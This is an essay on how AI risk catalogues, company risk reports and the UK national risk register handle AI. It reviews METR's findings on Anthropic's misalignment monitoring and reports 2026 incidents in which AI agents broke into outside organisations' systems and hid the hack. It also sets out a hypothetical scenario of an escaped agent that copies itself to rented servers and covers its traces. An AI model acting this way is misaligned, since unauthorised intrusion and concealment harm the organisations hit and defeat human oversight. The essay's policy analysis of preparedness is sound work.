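When Peter Slattery and colleagues launched the MIT AI Risk Repository in 2024, it contained 777 risks collected from 43 published classifications and sorted into seven domains and 23 subdomains. The average classification mentioned only 34% of the subdomains, and none mentioned more than 16 of the 23. This is good evidence that any single list of AI risks will have large gaps.

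A company can use the repository to check its coverage. Nearly all the risks that OpenAI and Anthropic track belong to two of the seven domains, misuse by malicious actors and the safety of AI systems themselves. Neither company's framework sets a threshold for discrimination, privacy, misinformation, people's dependence on AI, or economic and environmental harm. Some of these gaps are deliberate, but a company that makes the comparison has to give a reason for each. The repository contains only published risks, so, like the scholars' lists of global catastrophes, it cannot include a danger that nobody has described.

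### What outside reviewers concluded in 2026

Anthropic began publishing risk reports in February 2026, which gave outsiders more to examine. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research centre GovAI, welcomed the greater transparency but noted that the company still largely reports on itself. Anthropic also dropped its earlier promise to pause, regardless of what its competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

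Anthropic rated the risk from models automating research as very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support the rating. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might run without authorisation. Because METR assessed the same scenario at all four companies, none could drop the danger by changing its own definitions.

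In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was also less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. A danger can therefore be measurable when a company adds it to its list but no longer measurable a year later, once models reach the top of the scale.

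The same report disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Biological weapons were on Anthropic's list throughout that period, so no rule for choosing which risks to list could have prevented the failure.

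METR reviewed the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was also that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

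A reassuring test result is worth less if the tests may miss dangerous models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model passes the tests 90% of the time. If the tests catch 95% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 0.6%. If they catch only 40%, a pass lowers it to about 7%, which is little better than not testing. Anthropic could report a pass in either case, so a reader would need to know how often its tests catch models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous.

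## Advanced AI in national risk registers

AI developers choose which dangers of their own models to track, but governments must deal with the consequences if the companies' precautions fail. British officials have named AI in their risk documents since 2023. They treat it as a long-term trend or as something that worsens other risks, and have not given it its own entry among the emergencies they score and plan for. After AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers in summer 2026, ministers began preparing for such incidents through other channels.

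### How Britain has classed AI

AI first appeared in the UK register in 2023. CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* (2023) reported that officials classed AI as a chronic risk, and that they mentioned disinformation and threats to the economy without assessing them in detail. Officials also described AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute", according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023), but did not give it an acute entry. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned". CLTR made a similar objection and pointed out that AI could make accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation worse.

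In 2025 the UK government gave AI a four-page entry in its Chronic Risks Analysis. The entry covers biased outputs, poisoned training data, fraud, lost jobs and tax revenue, and a possible AI arms race between states. It links AI to two kinds of acute event, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both of which involve a person misusing the technology. It does not mention loss of control, although Britain had signed the Bletchley declaration of November 2023, which warned of "unintended issues of control". Officials gave no probabilities for any of the 26 chronic risks, because they thought such estimates worked less well for systemic, long-lasting problems.

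In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, named AI systems that might evade human control as a potential future risk. The following February an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, did not say whether it would. His reply, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points to AI's existing classification as a chronic risk and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

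A second question to DSIT that day was about how the government coordinates its preparations for such scenarios. The answer, DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, and research by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It doesn't name a coordinating mechanism. In spring 2026 the government had scenarios, but neither minister explained how a hospital or a local emergency planner would learn what to prepare for.

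The July 2026 edition kept this arrangement. In its guide, the UK government still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk and says officials monitor how AI affects the listed risks. For example, AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and easier for less skilled attackers. Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, spoke for the government about the new edition, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*.

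This approach is reasonable for misuse. A chemical attack carried out with a chatbot's help is still a chemical attack, and the register has entries for those. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center have written a "pre-mortem" of an AI-enabled terrorist attack, in which they assume the attack has happened and work out how it could have. They consider attacks that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026) that the AI used would most likely be a poorly safeguarded commercial model or an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run. The owner of an existing terrorism entry could use this analysis to revise its score.

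Evidence for raising the cyber scores is also accumulating. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. But a higher score for cyber attacks does little to help with events that nobody intended as attacks.

### The agent incidents and the October measures

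A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 reported that experts agreed existing AI systems could not undermine human control. Events that summer cast some doubt on this. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, also took steps to conceal the hack. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic disclosed two incidents, and Meta and Google one each.

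NCSC (2026) responded that developers need clear plans for the unexpected, and that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. The government said it would set up an "agentic AI incident response capability", which Computer Weekly compared to first responders for cyber attacks.

On 12 October, the government said in the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the NCSC and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It argued, reasonably, that such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and so would need new expertise. The government also said it would look at how to identify and report near misses, and explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI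 systems that evade human oversight.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI research organisation, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also worried that a duty to report might apply only to the operators of essential services. That would be a serious weakness, because OpenAI had to tell many organisations about its agents' activity, so a duty on the victims alone might produce few reports beyond what the developer chose to disclose. There would also be no victim to file a report if staff stopped an escaped agent before it reached anybody.

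On 30 November Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, told a parliamentary committee that the AI Security Institute believes AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it is not certain. He also said that attackers had used AI tools in a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to sign an agreement on AI in November 2027. The Bill would require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and a National Cyber Action Plan was due in the second week of December. These are all cyber security or diplomatic measures, and the July edition of the register remains current.

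### How other lists rank AI

In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranks 30th out of 33 risks for severity over the next two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk. But when respondents had to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4% chose AI, which put it eighth. A few respondents were evidently much more worried about AI in the near future than the rest.

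The low two-year rank also depends on how the Forum divides risks into categories. Disinformation ranks 2nd over two years and cyber insecurity 6th, and AI contributes to both. Respondents who expected AI to produce a wave of false news could rank disinformation highly without ranking AI highly. The British register has the same problem because officials count much of the harm from AI under other headings. The Forum also closed its survey in September 2025, well before the agent incidents, so next year's answers may be quite different.

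The EU-wide risk assessment due by the end of 2026 should show whether European officials plan for loss of control of AI as an emergency or leave it to the companies that must assess it under the Code of Practice.

### What an acute entry would add

An acute risk entry has a reasonable worst-case scenario, a lead department for the response, and figures that local planners can use. The Chronic Risks Analysis instead gives example mitigations, which the government warns may not be current policy. A scenario would also give officials something to rehearse. In 2027 ministers and hundreds of officials will take part in Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, a home defence exercise with simulated cyber threats. The organisers could include an escaped AI agent, but someone would first have to write a scenario describing what it does.

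In a July 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies, commissioned by the government, RAND Europe recommended much of the groundwork for an acute entry. According to the House of Lords Library, RAND Europe wanted governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and wanted developers to write escalation protocols and prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system. A department that owned an acute entry would have to do most of this work, because it could not write a response plan without knowing when an incident starts and who can stop it.

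There are reasonable objections to listing loss of control as an acute risk. Experts disagree about what it would look like, nobody has the data to put it in a likelihood band, and the register already covers its effects, such as a failed water supply. A scenario that scales up the Hugging Face incident to Britain can test all three objections.

### An escaped agent in the register's procedure

Suppose an agent escapes during a test at a foreign developer and uses similar methods against British targets. It gets into the control systems of two water companies and a hospital group, copies itself to rented servers and hides its traces. Defenders need several weeks to be sure it has gone.

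Officials could propose this scenario fairly easily, because DSIT already has loss-of-control scenarios and the incidents of 2026 would provide the written evidence the Cabinet Office asks for.

They would then have to decide whether it is a malicious risk. The methods are those of a criminal hacker, but nobody at the developer wanted this to happen, so it is closer to a chemical leak from a badly run factory. That comparison would also make clear who is responsible. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable told TechRadar that calling agents "rogue" was a dangerous way of deflecting blame.

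If officials classed the event as an accident, they would score it over five years instead of the two they use for attacks, even though AI changes quickly. The AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. At those rates, task length would grow about fivefold or twelvefold in 18 months, the time between the last two editions of the register. A five-year estimate would have to cover systems far more capable than any that officials could test.

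#### Whether there is an agreed scenario

Experts disagree about loss of control partly because the term covers two different problems. In passive loss of control, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it, people stop overseeing AI systems properly because the systems' decisions are too fast or opaque, because they trust machines too much, or because competitors have automated the same work. This would be gradual, so the chronic list is a sensible place for it. In active loss of control, a system undermines human oversight, which could happen in an afternoon. An acute entry needs a scenario only for the active kind. Officials could write that scenario without expert consensus, just as they wrote one for terrorist attacks without agreeing on which attack was coming.

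The greater danger is that officials would choose too mild a scenario, as they did for new diseases before Covid-19. If they based an AI entry on the incidents of 2026, they would plan for a few weeks of disruption and a developer that cooperates. They would learn little about a system that nobody can shut down, which some experts think could threaten human survival if it controlled weapons or financial systems. A single reasonable worst case cannot represent both, so this risk needs at least two scenarios. Officials are already considering this approach for the whole register.

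#### Whether the likelihood can be scored

The five incidents or groups of incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 provide some data, but not the kind needed to estimate the chance of a severe one. Suppose five more happen every year, and a fraction *q* of them turn into the severe version in Britain. The chance of at least one severe incident among the 25 over five years is then 1 − (1 − *q*)^25.

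| Share of incidents that become severe | Chance over five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% | 1 |

Five incidents without a disaster are too few to show which row is right. Even if one incident in ten became severe, there would be a 59% chance that none of the first five did. Reports of near misses would help, because they could show how often an agent gets past one safeguard and how often it gets past several.

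The objection about data is correct, but it is a weak reason for leaving the risk out. Officials have already given "digital resilience failure" a likelihood that spans three of the five bands. CLTR noted that the 2023 register also listed conventional and nuclear attacks on Britain without a public score. The government could likewise list loss of control with a scenario and a lead department but no position on the matrix.

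#### Whether existing entries cover it

The escaped AI agent would probably fail the rule against near-duplicates, because the register already includes a cyber attack on a water company. Customers would lose water in either case, and planners would need the same tankers and bottled water.

The response to the cause would be different, however. Police can't arrest an AI agent, and threats of retaliation won't deter it. The developer may be the only organisation that can recognise the agent's traces or switch off the model, and it may be in another country. The hospitals and companies trying to defend themselves may also be running the same model. The government explained its October measures by saying that agent incidents need new expertise and capabilities, which is a good argument against relying on the existing entries. Relying on the influenza entry before Covid-19 similarly left Britain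 without mass testing.

As a simple compromise, officials could add an escaped AI agent as a linked scenario, a variant of a cyber attack. The register would still avoid listing the same effects twice, and somebody would have to plan how to stop the agent. However, the variant would probably be left to the cyber security community, even though an agent might do its damage by manipulating people or moving money.

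### Planning without a probability

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) distinguishes risk, where somebody can estimate how likely and how severe an event is, from uncertainty, where nobody can reliably estimate one or both. AI can help with some cyber tasks, for example, but nobody can say how much this will raise the number of attacks across an economy. The paper summarises *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers produced with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

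If governments choose to wait for better estimates, conclusive evidence may come too late to prevent the harm. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote that the government would legislate on AI "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist". Break-ins at other people's organisations provided that evidence within months. They did far less damage than they might have, partly through luck.

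The guide's alternative is to make society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the ability to adapt as knowledge improves. For the escaped agent, this might mean the following:

- Reducing vulnerabilities: find and fix weak points before an agent does. Two government pilots with advanced AI have already helped deal with more than 1,000 potential ones. Water companies could also make sure that their staff can still run a plant by hand.
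- Limiting the spread: separate control systems from office networks, and agree in advance how cloud companies will cut off an agent that is running on their servers. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, wants those companies to be legally liable for escaped systems on their hardware.
- Keeping the ability to adapt: collect reports of near misses, set dates for reviewing the plan, and avoid changes that are hard to reverse, such as dismissing the last people who know how to work without the AI.

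Many of these measures are worthwhile whatever the chance of an AI agent escaping. Suppose water companies could spend £10 million to halve the damage from a cyber attack that would otherwise cost £1 billion. Officials put the chance of a cyber attack on water infrastructure at 5–25% over two years. Even at 5%, the measure would prevent £25 million of damage on average, which is more than it costs, without counting any risk from AI agents.

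Some measures, such as regular drills with foreign AI developers, help only against agents. If the drills cost £1 million and would prevent £500 million of damage in a severe incident, they are worthwhile when the chance of such an incident is above 0.2%, the boundary between likelihood scores of 1 and 2. Officials would still have to judge whether the probability is above or below 0.2%, but that is much easier than choosing among five bands.

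#### What this would change in a register

Under this approach, officials would include a risk if it had a plausible path to serious harm and the country would cope badly with it, without requiring a minimum probability. Dangers that do not exist yet, such as mirror life, could pass that test.

In 2023, CLTR proposed that officials assess vulnerability alongside likelihood, including the precautions in place, how well they work, the plans for a crisis and how fast the harm would develop. A register entry for an escaped AI agent could record how many essential services can run without their networks, and how many hours it takes to reach a developer and have a model shut down. An exercise can measure those hours, so vulnerability may be easier to check than the likelihood of something that has never happened.

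The main drawback of the Mila approach is that a modern country depends on thousands of systems that could fail, and a list of them does not show a minister where to spend first. Likelihood scores are often poor, but they stop planners from treating an invasion by sea and a cold winter as equally pressing. The Mila approach is probably best used for the few risks whose likelihood officials cannot estimate even roughly, with the existing matrix kept for floods and power cuts.

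It would also work less well for AI than for floods, because Britain can reduce only some of the vulnerabilities. Companies abroad develop most of the leading models and run the tests from which agents might escape. The AI Security Institute can check models for dangerous abilities before release only if it gets access to them. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with British testers until American testers had examined them, and the British government had to negotiate with the White House to keep its access.
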